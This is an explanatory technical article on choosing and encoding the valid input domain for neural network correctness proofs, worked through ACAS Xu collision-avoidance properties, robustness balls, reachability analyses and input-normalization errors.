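# Specifying the valid input domain for neural network correctness properties

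## Why a proof about a network needs a set of valid inputs

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. A proof covers infinitely many inputs at once, while testing examines only the particular inputs that are run. This makes proofs attractive for flight software, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But a proof applies only to the stated set, so the choice of set largely determines how useful the proof is.

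### The form of a property

For this purpose, a network is a function N from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ. It maps n real numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, to m real numbers, such as class scores or a steering command. Most networks compute this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once training has fixed the weights, N is an exact mathematical object, and one can prove theorems about it.

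The obvious theorem to want is "N recognises dogs correctly". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains why nobody proves it: a formal statement would have to define when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. Researchers prove narrower things instead. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives them a common shape:

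> For all x, if x satisfies the precondition, then N(x) satisfies the postcondition.

A property's precondition specifies which inputs the property covers, and its postcondition specifies what the output must satisfy for those inputs. For a robot's controller, the precondition might cover every state with an obstacle to the robot's right, and the postcondition might forbid the output "move right". Some papers use other names for these; *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for instance, uses "input specification" and "output specification".

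A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. In practice, it searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that if the verifier shows no counterexample exists, the property is a theorem, and if it finds one, it returns it. A verifier can also stop without an answer. The method in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) sometimes fails to prove a true property, a deliberate tradeoff that lets it run on much larger networks than exact methods could handle at the time.

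Nothing in this procedure checks whether the precondition was a sensible one.

### Inputs that occur and inputs in the proof

The valid input set, V, contains the inputs that can occur in the intended use of the network. V depends on factors such as cameras, roads, patients and weather, and usually nobody knows it exactly. The claimed domain, D, is the set over which the verifier proves the property. The precondition describes D in a few lines of a specification file.

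If D contains points outside V, the verifier may return an off-domain counterexample, an input in D but not in V that violates the postcondition. The violation is mathematically real but will never happen in operation, so the proof fails even though the network may have no relevant fault. Albarghouthi gives the extreme example of replacing an image classifier with a smaller one and requiring the two to agree on every possible input. That property is almost bound to fail, but most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and it doesn't matter if the two classifiers label noise differently.

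If D instead misses part of V, the proof can succeed even though the network fails in use, and the verifier's output shows no sign of the gap. This mistake is more dangerous than making D too wide, which mostly wastes effort.

Here V is the set of valid inputs and D is the domain used in the specification. If V ⊆ D, a property proved for all of D holds for every valid input. A counterexample found in D is certain to be a real fault if D ⊆ V. Only D = V gives both guarantees. Someone who does not know V exactly can use two domains, one that contains V for proofs and one that lies within V for finding bugs. They can also use only the larger domain and check whether each counterexample is a valid input. This is often feasible, because a person can look at an image and see that it is just noise. Inspecting individual inputs cannot establish that V ⊆ D, because that is a claim about every input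 the network will ever receive.

When V ⊆ D is unrealistic, a weaker measure is coverage, the probability that an input the network receives in operation lies in D. If the property holds throughout D and coverage is c, the probability that an input received in operation violates the property is at most 1 − c. The accuracy of this bound depends on how accurately c is estimated.

The shape of D matters too, because verifiers cannot handle arbitrary sets. The simplest shape is a box, which puts a lower and an upper bound on each input separately. A polytope is a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities define, so it can also tie inputs to one another. Every box is a polytope. In their survey of shapes for text classifiers, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that boxes are the cheapest to construct and that every verifier accepts them, which goes a long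 way towards explaining why boxes are everywhere in this field. (How a specification language expresses anything richer is a separate matter.)

### A network with two inputs

Take two sensors that measure the same temperature, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose their readings never differ by more than 0.1. The network is

> N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

the amount by which the first reading exceeds the second. It is a single unit, though a useful one: Bollig builds a network for the larger of two numbers by adding x₂ to exactly this expression. The valid input set V is the part of the unit square where |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1. It is a polytope, a diagonal strip with six corners, and it fills 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the square.

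If D is the whole unit square, the verifier can refute the property N ≤ 0.2 by returning the point (1, 0), where N = 1. This is an off-domain counterexample, since the sensors never disagree that much. Discarding it does not help, because the property fails on the entire triangle where x₁ − x₂ > 0.2, which covers 32% of the square and lies entirely outside V. On V, N never exceeds 0.1, so the property holds with a margin of at least 0.1. The proof needs an inequality that relates x₁ to x₂. Tightening the range of each sensor would not work, because V contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the smallest box around it is the full square.

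Now take the stricter property N ≤ 0.05, and let D be the part of V where x₁ ≤ x₂, perhaps because the first sensor read low in all the logs. On D, x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so N is 0 everywhere and the proof is immediate. But (0.6, 0.5) is also a valid input, and N = 0.1 there, which violates the property. If operating inputs are spread evenly over V, the coverage of D is one half, and the property fails on about 24% of operating inputs. That failure rate is within the 1 − c bound, but a reader told only that the property was "verified" would not expect it.

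The example also shows that the exact position of D's edge matters. On V the property N ≤ 0.1 is true, with equality along one side of the strip. Widening the strip by a thousandth makes the property false. The organisers of the field's annual competition ran into this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a small numerical tolerance. In principle, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it with a point just outside the domain, and the judges would have to count both as correct. Since 2026, a submitted input has to satisfy the input constraints exactly. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still applies to outputs, where rounding differs between machines, but a counterexample that relies on it cannot overturn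 another tool's proof.

### Why nobody can write V down for images

Six inequalities defined V for the two sensors. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) estimate how many photographs are possible. A colour image of 1200 by 1200 pixels consists of 4.32 million numbers, each from 0 to 255, which allows more than 10^6,000,000 combinations. Many of those would look like random noise. A camera could capture far fewer, but a very conservative lower bound on their number is still 10^400, which is too many to list.

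The valid inputs could be defined by a rule instead of a list, but no one has such a rule. One that separates pictures of household objects from every other arrangement of pixels looks about as hard to write as the recogniser itself. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people turn to machine learning when they cannot write the definition down, but verification then requires that definition.

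Sampling does not solve this problem either. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image collections are rarely random samples of the images a network will be given, since collectors favour whatever is easy to find or photograph, and the images in a given setting can change over the years. They allow that some settings come close. For example, all the X-rays one hospital takes in a year may serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays only, provided X-rays change little from year to year.

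Researchers often picture V for such data as lying near a data manifold, a thin, curved part of the input space around which real data gather. In one of Qin and colleagues' experiments, which models a pendulum, the manifold is simple enough to write out. The network predicts the pendulum's motion from three inputs, cos θ, sin θ and ω/10, where θ is the angle and ω the angular velocity. All three lie between −1 and 1, so the natural box is a cube. But cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so every possible state lies on the surface of a cylinder inside that cube. Because a surface has no volume, a point drawn at random from the cube is, with probability 1, not a possible state of the pendulum. Images presumably have a similar structure, but without a known equation.

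### Small balls around test points

Qin and colleagues were candid about what they did next. Ideally, they wrote, one would verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but they could not say what a reasonable input to a recogniser of handwritten digits is. They settled for a weaker domain around each point x₀ of the test set:

> D = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ}.

The norm ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so this "ball" of radius δ is a box with sides of length 2δ. The justification was that test points are valid, and inputs close to a valid point should be reasonable too. The construction is attractive because it needs no knowledge of the application and because, for a classifier, the correct answer throughout the ball is the label of its centre.

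The resulting property, that the classification stays the same throughout the ball, is called local robustness. It remains the most widely studied property in the field, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification*. The 2026 competition still includes many examples of it. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for vision transformers that perturbs small test photographs by 1/255 of the brightness range, and a traffic-sign benchmark that uses three test images per network. Benchmarks for control systems more often use ranges of physical state, in one case the whole state space.

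Even a small ball around a valid input can contain impossible inputs. In the pendulum experiment, a ball of radius 0.06 around the state cos θ = 1, sin θ = 0 contains the point (0.94, 0), which would require the half-metre rod to be three centimetres shorter. A power-grid benchmark in the competition perturbs the electrical loads around a known workable case, and its proposers acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. The problem is slight for photographs at small radii such as 1/255, because a person would still accept the changed picture as the same photograph.

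The inputs that the balls leave out are a much bigger problem. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Within each digit class, even the two closest images were separated by well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Larger balls don't solve this, because the network misclassifies some images inside them. One training image of a 1 is the nearest neighbour of an unseen test image more than 0.2 away, but at distance 0.2 there is already an altered image that the network reads as an 8. Coverage is better in low dimensions but still poor. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, Geng, Wang and colleagues drew the region of one head-on encounter in which a weak left turn is the right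 advice. Verified balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of that region.

Casadio and colleagues measured the trade-off for text using two small classifiers, one that spots questions like "Are you a robot?" and one that spots medical queries. Each worked on sentences that another model had converted into 30 numbers. They placed a cube of radius 0.005 around every known sentence of the relevant class. A verifier proved the classifier correct throughout 88.67% of the cubes for the robot questions and 97.86% for the medical ones. They then reworded the same sentences automatically, with changes such as typing errors, dropped words and different tenses. Of the new versions, 1.95% fell inside a cube for the robot questions and 0.09% (10 out of 11,209) for the medical ones. Questions written from scratch would probably fall inside the cubes even less often, since the reworded sentences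 were all variants of the ones at the centres.

With cubes ten times as wide, the shares rose to 38.47% and 28.49%, but the same verifier could prove none of the robot cubes and only 5% of the medical ones. A more exact verifier proved 1.79% of the robot cubes and 37.96% of the medical ones. Some of the remaining failures may be mistakes on real sentences. Others may be off-domain, because most points in such a cube correspond to no sentence, and a failed proof does not show which kind it is.

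## ACAS Xu: input boxes set by physical quantities

When a network's inputs are physical measurements, the bounds of an input box can come from the application instead of from test points. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs. Researchers have compared verifiers on the same ten ACAS Xu properties since 2017.

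### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems under development to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment that large airliners must carry. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and the networks built for it advise only turns. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. They computed a score for every action at every point of a grid of states. The grid has 120 million points with five scores at each, according to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. The first tables filled hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping entries where the scores barely change reduced them to about 2 GB, which may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware.

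A neural network can approximate the scores in much less space. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a set of 45 networks, with 300 ReLU units each, that together need less than 3 MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter between the ownship, which is the aircraft carrying the system, and the intruder, which is the aircraft it has to avoid. Two of the seven pick the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values from 0 to 100. The other five are the network's inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, took their operating ranges from the ranges used in training:

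| Input | Meaning | Operating range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π rad |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Both angles increase anticlockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). Every second, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

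### Bounds with units

An engineer can check every side of this box. The distance limit of 60,760 ft is ten nautical miles, beyond which the system gives clear-of-conflict whatever the other inputs are. The engineer can compare that limit with the range of a sensor, and the speed limits with the performance of an aircraft. The upper bound for a pixel in a photograph can't be checked this way, because no data sheet gives the right value.

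The inputs also constrain each other very little. Unlike the two temperature readings, which had to lie close together, an intruder can be at any distance and in any direction, with any heading and speed, so nearly every point in the ACAS Xu box describes a geometrically possible arrangement of two aircraft. The exceptions are minor. At ρ = 0 the direction θ has no meaning, though the network still receives a value for it, and ψ = −π and ψ = π represent the same heading.

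*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a maximum ground speed of 600 knots (1,013 ft/s) from the aviation standards for the finished ACAS X systems, but the prototype's training range goes up to 1,200 ft/s (711 knots). Under the standards, an intruder in high-altitude airspace is also expected to close in at no more than 400 knots from the rear or 566 knots from the side. The box includes an encounter in which an intruder at 1,200 ft/s is behind an ownship at 100 ft/s and closes in at 652 knots. Closing speed depends on both speeds and both angles, so no box can express a limit on it.

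Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, working on five of the same 45 networks, used distances up to 87,472 ft and top speeds of 1,145 ft/s. Specialists apparently don't fully agree on the operating range of ACAS Xu. But they disagree about numbers that someone can look up or measure, which makes the disagreement much easier to settle than one about which photographs are valid inputs.

### The property boxes

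Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and listed their bounds in an appendix. The table below shows five of the input boxes, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Where a property gives no upper or lower bound for an input, the table uses the limit of the operating range. The last column gives each box's share of the operating range's volume.

| Property | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Share |
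|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ≥ 3.10 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 960 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 6 | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to 3.141592, or −3.141592 to −0.7 | −3.141592 to −3.141592 + 0.005 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7 | 0 to 60,760 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 1 |
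| 8 | 0 to 60,760 | −3.141592 to −0.75 × 3.141592 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

Each property's share of the input domain is the product of one fraction per input. Property 1 covers 4,812 of the 60,760 ft of distance, 55 of the 1,100 ft/s of ownship speed and 60 of the 1,200 ft/s of intruder speed, so its share is 0.0792 × 0.05 × 0.05. The five fractions for property 3 are 0.00494, 0.0191, 0.00662, 0.2 and 0.2. Property 7 covers everything except the tiny regions lost by rounding π.

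The postconditions are short:

- Property 1 requires the score for clear-of-conflict to be at most 1,500, in all 45 networks.
- Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. It requires that clear-of-conflict not be the best action, in 42 networks.
- Property 6 requires clear-of-conflict for a distant intruder. It applies to one network, for aircraft at the same altitude with clear-of-conflict as the previous advisory.
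- Property 7 forbids strong turns when τ is 100 seconds and the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict.
- Property 8 allows only clear-of-conflict or a weak left turn when τ is 100 seconds and the previous advisory was a weak left turn.

So the precondition also includes τ and the previous advisory, which are specified by the choice of network and do not appear in the bounds.

Five of the ten properties apply to the network in property 6, and their boxes together fill about 0.07% of the volume of its operating range. None of the ten properties constrains that network in the rest of the range. These volume shares do not measure what fraction of real encounters the properties cover, because real encounters are not spread evenly over the range.

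### What Reluplex found in 2017

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU units. It proved property 1 for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. Property 3 held in all 42 networks and took under eight hours. Property 6, which involves a single network, took 50 hours. Reluplex produced no answer for property 7, whose box is the whole operating range. Katz and colleagues attributed this to the large domain and the particular network.

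Property 8 was false. After 11 hours, Reluplex returned an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 has the same input box as property 1 and requires that clear-of-conflict never get the worst score of the five advisories. Katz and colleagues checked it on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn; one satisfied it and 35 violated it. They judged the violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep turning even when the intruder is far away. On this reading, the inputs were legitimate and the postcondition was wrong. But the explanation seems incomplete, because a network can repeat a left turn by scoring only that turn better than clear-of-conflict. A violation of property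 2 means that clear-of-conflict scored worse than all four turns, including those in the opposite direction.

Applying the 600-knot limit would put all 35 violations outside the valid domain, but it would also make the 41 proofs of property 1 vacuous. Both sets of results cover only ownship speeds of at least 1,145 ft/s (678 knots), so the limit cannot justify dismissing the violations while still counting the proofs.

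The ten properties are still in use. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each verifier 116 seconds per instance, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. They also ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, following later work by the original authors, which makes 186 instances with the other six properties. For property 3, this adds the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, which cover a previous advisory of clear-of-conflict and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. With a minute or more until the aircraft lose vertical separation, clear-of-conflict may well be the right advisory for an intruder dead ahead. These three instances are still suitable for comparing verifiers, but a violation in one of them may not be a fault in the system.

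### Checking the boxes against their descriptions

Each property comes with a sentence in English, and since the bounds have units, a reader can check whether the box matches the sentence.

Property 3 is about an intruder that is "directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship". An exactly opposite heading is ψ = π or, equivalently, ψ = −π. The box requires ψ ≥ 3.10, so it includes headings up to 2.4° from exactly opposite on one side but omits those on the other side, where ψ is just above −π. Half of the nearly head-on headings are therefore missing, although the range for θ is symmetric. The 42 proofs do not cover the missing headings, and nothing in ReLU networks guarantees that a network behaves the same in mirror-image encounters. A second box with ψ ≤ −3.10 would include them. Property 6 already uses two boxes, one for intruders on the left and one for intruders on the right.

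Property 6 also has the opposite defect, because its distances run to 62,000 ft but the operating range ends at 60,760 ft. The system ignores the network's output in the last 1,240 ft, so a counterexample there would be outside the valid domain. The excess did no harm in this case, because Reluplex proved the property on the larger box.

The properties' descriptions are also broader than their input boxes. Property 6 is described as requiring a clear-of-conflict advisory if the intruder is "sufficiently far away", but its box includes only intruders that fly within 0.3° of the opposite heading, on one side of it, and that lie at least 40° off the ownship's nose. Property 8 reads like a general rule for large vertical separation, but it covers only intruders behind the ownship and to its right, with both aircraft flying fast and in nearly the same direction. Property 4, about a slower intruder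 straight ahead and moving away, sets ψ = 0 exactly, so its box has no volume and excludes an intruder whose heading differs by even a hundredth of a degree.

None of this makes the proofs wrong. It does mean that the English sentences are a poor guide to what Reluplex proved.

### Can these states occur in flight?

A point in the box may describe an encounter that is geometrically possible but would never occur, because the system would have turned the ownship away long before. Property 5 is the clearest example. It requires a strong right turn when an intruder is "near and approaching from the left", with a distance between 250 and 400 ft and both aircraft at the same altitude. Aviation counts a separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically as a near mid-air collision, the event that ACAS Xu exists to prevent. Every input in property 5's box is therefore already a near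 mid-air collision, and none would occur if the system worked.

Arithmetic on property 3 similarly shows two cases in which the advisory does not determine whether the aircraft collide. The aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 ft/s, so they pass each other within a second. At these angles they pass less than 200 ft apart, even if the ownship turns, because a strong turn moves it sideways by only about 30 ft in that second. If they are at the same altitude, no advisory can prevent the near collision. If τ is 5 seconds or more and both fly straight on, they are thousands of feet apart again before they lose vertical separation, so no turn is necessary.

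So these properties test whether the network has learned a sensible pattern. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call them "only sanity checks". Safety depends on what happens over many seconds, as the network's advice changes the position of the aircraft and the new position changes the advice. A closed-loop analysis covers this feedback, while the ten properties are open-loop because each concerns a single run of the network. The natural input domain for a closed-loop system is its reachable set, which contains every state that can arise from an allowed starting state.

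The reachable set depends on the network. The two-sensor network N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can illustrate this. Suppose that the readings start out equal, that each second drift adds between 0 and 0.05 to the difference d = x₁ − x₂, and that a controller reduces d by half of the network's output. Then

> d(next) = d − N/2 + drift = d/2 + drift,

and d always stays below 0.1, the limit that the first section assumed. Now replace the network with one whose output is half as large. The update becomes d(next) = 0.75 d + drift, and d can climb towards 0.2. The sensors and the drift are the same as before, but the old precondition d ≤ 0.1 now misses valid inputs. For the same reason, nobody can write down the reachable set of an ACAS Xu network before training it, and retraining the network means computing the set again.

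### Working forwards from the first sighting

Forward reachability follows the system through time from its allowed starting states. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. They divided the input space into small cells and used a verifier to determine which advisories the network can give within each cell. For each of those advisories, they used the equations of motion to compute a region that contains every state possible one second later, and marked all cells that overlap this region. They repeated the procedure from the marked cells until it marked a cell with a near collision or the marked set stopped changing.

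The marked cells form a union of boxes, which a verifier can use directly. The union contains every reachable state as long as the aircraft follow the assumed equations. It also contains unreachable states, because the method treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible throughout it and marks a whole cell when the region touches a corner. Extra states in this or any other domain that is too wide can make a safety proof fail, but they do not invalidate a proof that succeeds.

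Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the intruder never comes closer than 1,046 ft, using 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. The proof assumes that the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and turns at exactly the advised rate, and that the intruder flies in a straight line at 185 ft/s. It failed when the turn rates were slightly uncertain. After retraining the networks to give advice more readily, they could prove safety with an uncertainty of 0.2° per second. They found no proof for equal speeds. They also had to give the networks x and y positions instead of distance and direction, because the bounds in the original coordinates were too loose.

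Their verifier examined every cell, reachable or not. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, designed a method that examines only reachable states. They started the intruder on a circle around the ownship at an assumed sensor range of 8,000 ft, heading into the circle, and followed the encounter in continuous time. They too fixed both speeds, at 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder.

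Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied forward reachability to five of the original networks, those for aircraft at the same altitude. They chose ten encounters on a collision course and allowed for uncertainty in the starting position, for example 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other. In all ten, two tools proved that the aircraft stay apart. They stated that the ten cases do not cover the whole state space.

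### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted a proof for the whole operating range of the original networks, and they used backward reachability. This method starts from the near collisions and finds the states that could have come before them. If the search runs out of predecessors before it reaches an allowed starting state, no collision can occur.

The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, and the analysis checks for collisions once per second. A collision found under these assumptions is hard to dismiss, because it happens without wind or pilot delay. A proof of safety would be correspondingly weak, because real flights include both.

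The difficulty in going backwards lies in the network. The motion is easy to reverse, because at a fixed turn rate it is linear, but one also has to find all states in which the network would have given the advisory in question. Bak and Tran avoided this problem through quantization. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so that only finitely many inputs remain and one can simply run the network on each. The method then works as follows:

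1. Divide all near collisions into small sets. With steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, there are 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that region, and keep those for which a network gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart.

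In the second case, the rounded system has a path from a legitimate start to a collision. Bak and Tran replayed that path with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they halved one of the rounding steps and tried again.

Bak and Tran usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one case, the ownship is slow and the intruder comes from beyond the sensor range. The system orders a turn as soon as it can, but too late. In another, the intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving out of its path, and the system turns the ownship back into the path. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as θ jumps from −π to π. They consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The box of property 3 stops at the same kind of jump.

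These collisions don't contradict the ten proofs by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, because those proofs cover small sets of starting positions. But judging the system by those ten cases would have been misleading.

Random testing would probably have missed the more extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters over the full operating range. With the aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, nearly all with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch. In 150 million such encounters, the fastest ownship to collide flew at 343 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

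### The speed range with a proof

Because most collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With steps of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, the search checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, it could not rule out a collision, and searching with finer steps led to the discovery of the real collision at 964.1 ft/s.

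The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs. Bak and Tran point out that the original networks could still be unsafe in this range, so an aircraft that relied on the proof would have to round its inputs in flight. The restricted domain makes up 18% of the ownship's speed range, and nearly all of it lies above the 600 knots (1,013 ft/s) that the standards allow. Between 100 and 1,013 ft/s, the proof covers only speeds of 1,000 ft/s and above.

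Within its domain, the proof also shows that some inputs in property 3's box never occur. In one such input, two aircraft are at the same altitude, 1,800 ft apart and closing at 2,200 ft/s, with the ownship flying at 1,100 ft/s. One second later they would be 400 ft apart, which counts as a near collision. The rounded system never reaches a near collision at these speeds, so it never reaches the earlier state either.

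All of this assumes that the intruder flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, varied that assumption in simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. With all the state variables drawn at random, 0.0008% of encounters with a straight-flying intruder ended in a collision. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, between 0.04% and 0.06% did, at least fifty times as many. The intruder's manoeuvres are not an input to the network, and bounds on the five inputs cannot express them, but they affect which inputs occur. Sheikhi and Bak thought that the tools of the time could not verify the unmodified system over its full range.

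### Results from 2026

Backward analysis without rounding remains difficult. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), no scalable algorithm computes the backward reachable set of a network-controlled system directly. The paper's method encloses the true set in a box by finding lower and upper bounds for each state variable. It then searches for the largest part of that box from which the system is guaranteed to move into the target.

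The choice between an outer and an inner approximation depends on the purpose. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes the states from which a system may reach a target from those from which it must. Ruling out collisions requires a set that contains every state that may lead to one, so an outer approximation is safe. Showing that an aircraft will arrive somewhere requires a set that contains only states from which it must arrive, so an inner approximation is safe. The paper also notes that some earlier work counted every state from which some permitted control could reach the target. That set does not depend on the network, but it can be much larger than the set for the installed controller.

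Christensen and colleagues checked a finite domain instead of a continuous one. They used an open-source system of the HorizontalCAS type, with both speeds fixed at 200 ft/s, in which each of 40 networks has a grid of 53,792 possible inputs. They ran the networks on every grid point and compared the advisory with the one in the original table. Wherever the two differed, they stored the correct advisory in a small extra table that the system consults first. The combination, which they call a safety net, agrees with the original table at every grid point. This helps in flight only if the system maps each measurement to a grid point, as Bak and Tran's rounded system does. The check establishes only agreement with the table, so if the table itself leads to a collision, the safety net does too.

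The horizontal networks needed corrections on a far larger share of the grid than the networks for a companion system that advises climbs and descents. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the angles are the cause, particularly the jump between −180° and 180°. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which would remove the jump but also change the shape of the valid input set. An interval describes the range of θ exactly, but no box could exactly describe the valid pairs of sin θ and cos θ, for the same reason as with the pendulum.

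## Writing the domain in a form a verifier accepts

An engineer states the domain of ACAS Xu property 1 in physical units: the intruder is at least 55,947.691 ft away, the ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, and the intruder flies at 60 ft/s or less. A verifier needs the same domain as constraints on the network's five inputs, which are often not in feet or radians. Someone has to convert the statement, and the verifier cannot check the conversion.

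### From feet to network inputs

Networks usually train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so developers normalize each input by subtracting a constant μ and dividing by a constant σ:

> x′ = (x − μ) / σ.

Two versions of the ACAS Xu networks are in circulation, according to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. One takes physical units. The version in the competition's benchmarks takes normalized inputs, with these constants:

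| Input | μ | σ | Normalized range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| θ and ψ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The lower bound on distance becomes (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6, and the upper limit of 60,760 ft becomes 0.67986. The bounds on the two speeds become 0.45 and −0.45. The round values 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45 suggest that Katz and colleagues chose the box in normalized units and then converted it to feet, which would explain the odd threshold of 55,947.691 ft.

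A box stays a box under this conversion, because each input has its own shift and scale. In an inequality that involves several inputs, the coefficients change. Suppose the engineer adds a limit to property 3, which covers nearly head-on encounters: the two speeds may add up to at most 2,100 ft/s. Replacing each speed by μ + σx′ gives

> 1,100 v′_own + 1,200 v′_int ≤ 850.

### Mistakes that raise no error

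A verifier accepts any five intervals, so a wrong conversion produces a valid query about a different domain. If the engineer forgets the shift in property 1, the distance runs from 0.928 to 1.008, which corresponds to 75,739 to 80,551 ft in the network's scaling. All of D then lies beyond the operating limit of 60,760 ft, and a proof over it applies to no real encounter.

A wrong scale can be harder to notice. The operating range is 60,760 ft wide, so 60,760 is a natural guess for σ. It gives bounds of 0.595 and 0.674, which look plausible but correspond to 55,651 and 60,424 ft, so D gains 297 ft at the near end and loses 336 ft at the far end. Giving the correct normalized box to the network that expects physical units is a cruder mistake, because the box then describes an intruder about eight inches away with a negative speed.

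The most deceptive mistake is one that makes D empty. For example, the combined speed limit of 2,100 ft/s is about 1,244 knots. If the engineer enters 1,244 as feet per second, no point in property 3's box satisfies the limit, because the two speeds in that box add up to at least 1,940 ft/s. An empty domain contains no counterexample, so the verifier reports that the property holds, whatever the postcondition is.

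Running the verifier without the postcondition, so that it searches for any point in D, shows whether the domain is empty. If it returns a point, converting that point back to feet would reveal the missing shift. This check would probably miss the wrong scale, so converting every bound back is also worthwhile.

### Boxes, unions and linear constraints

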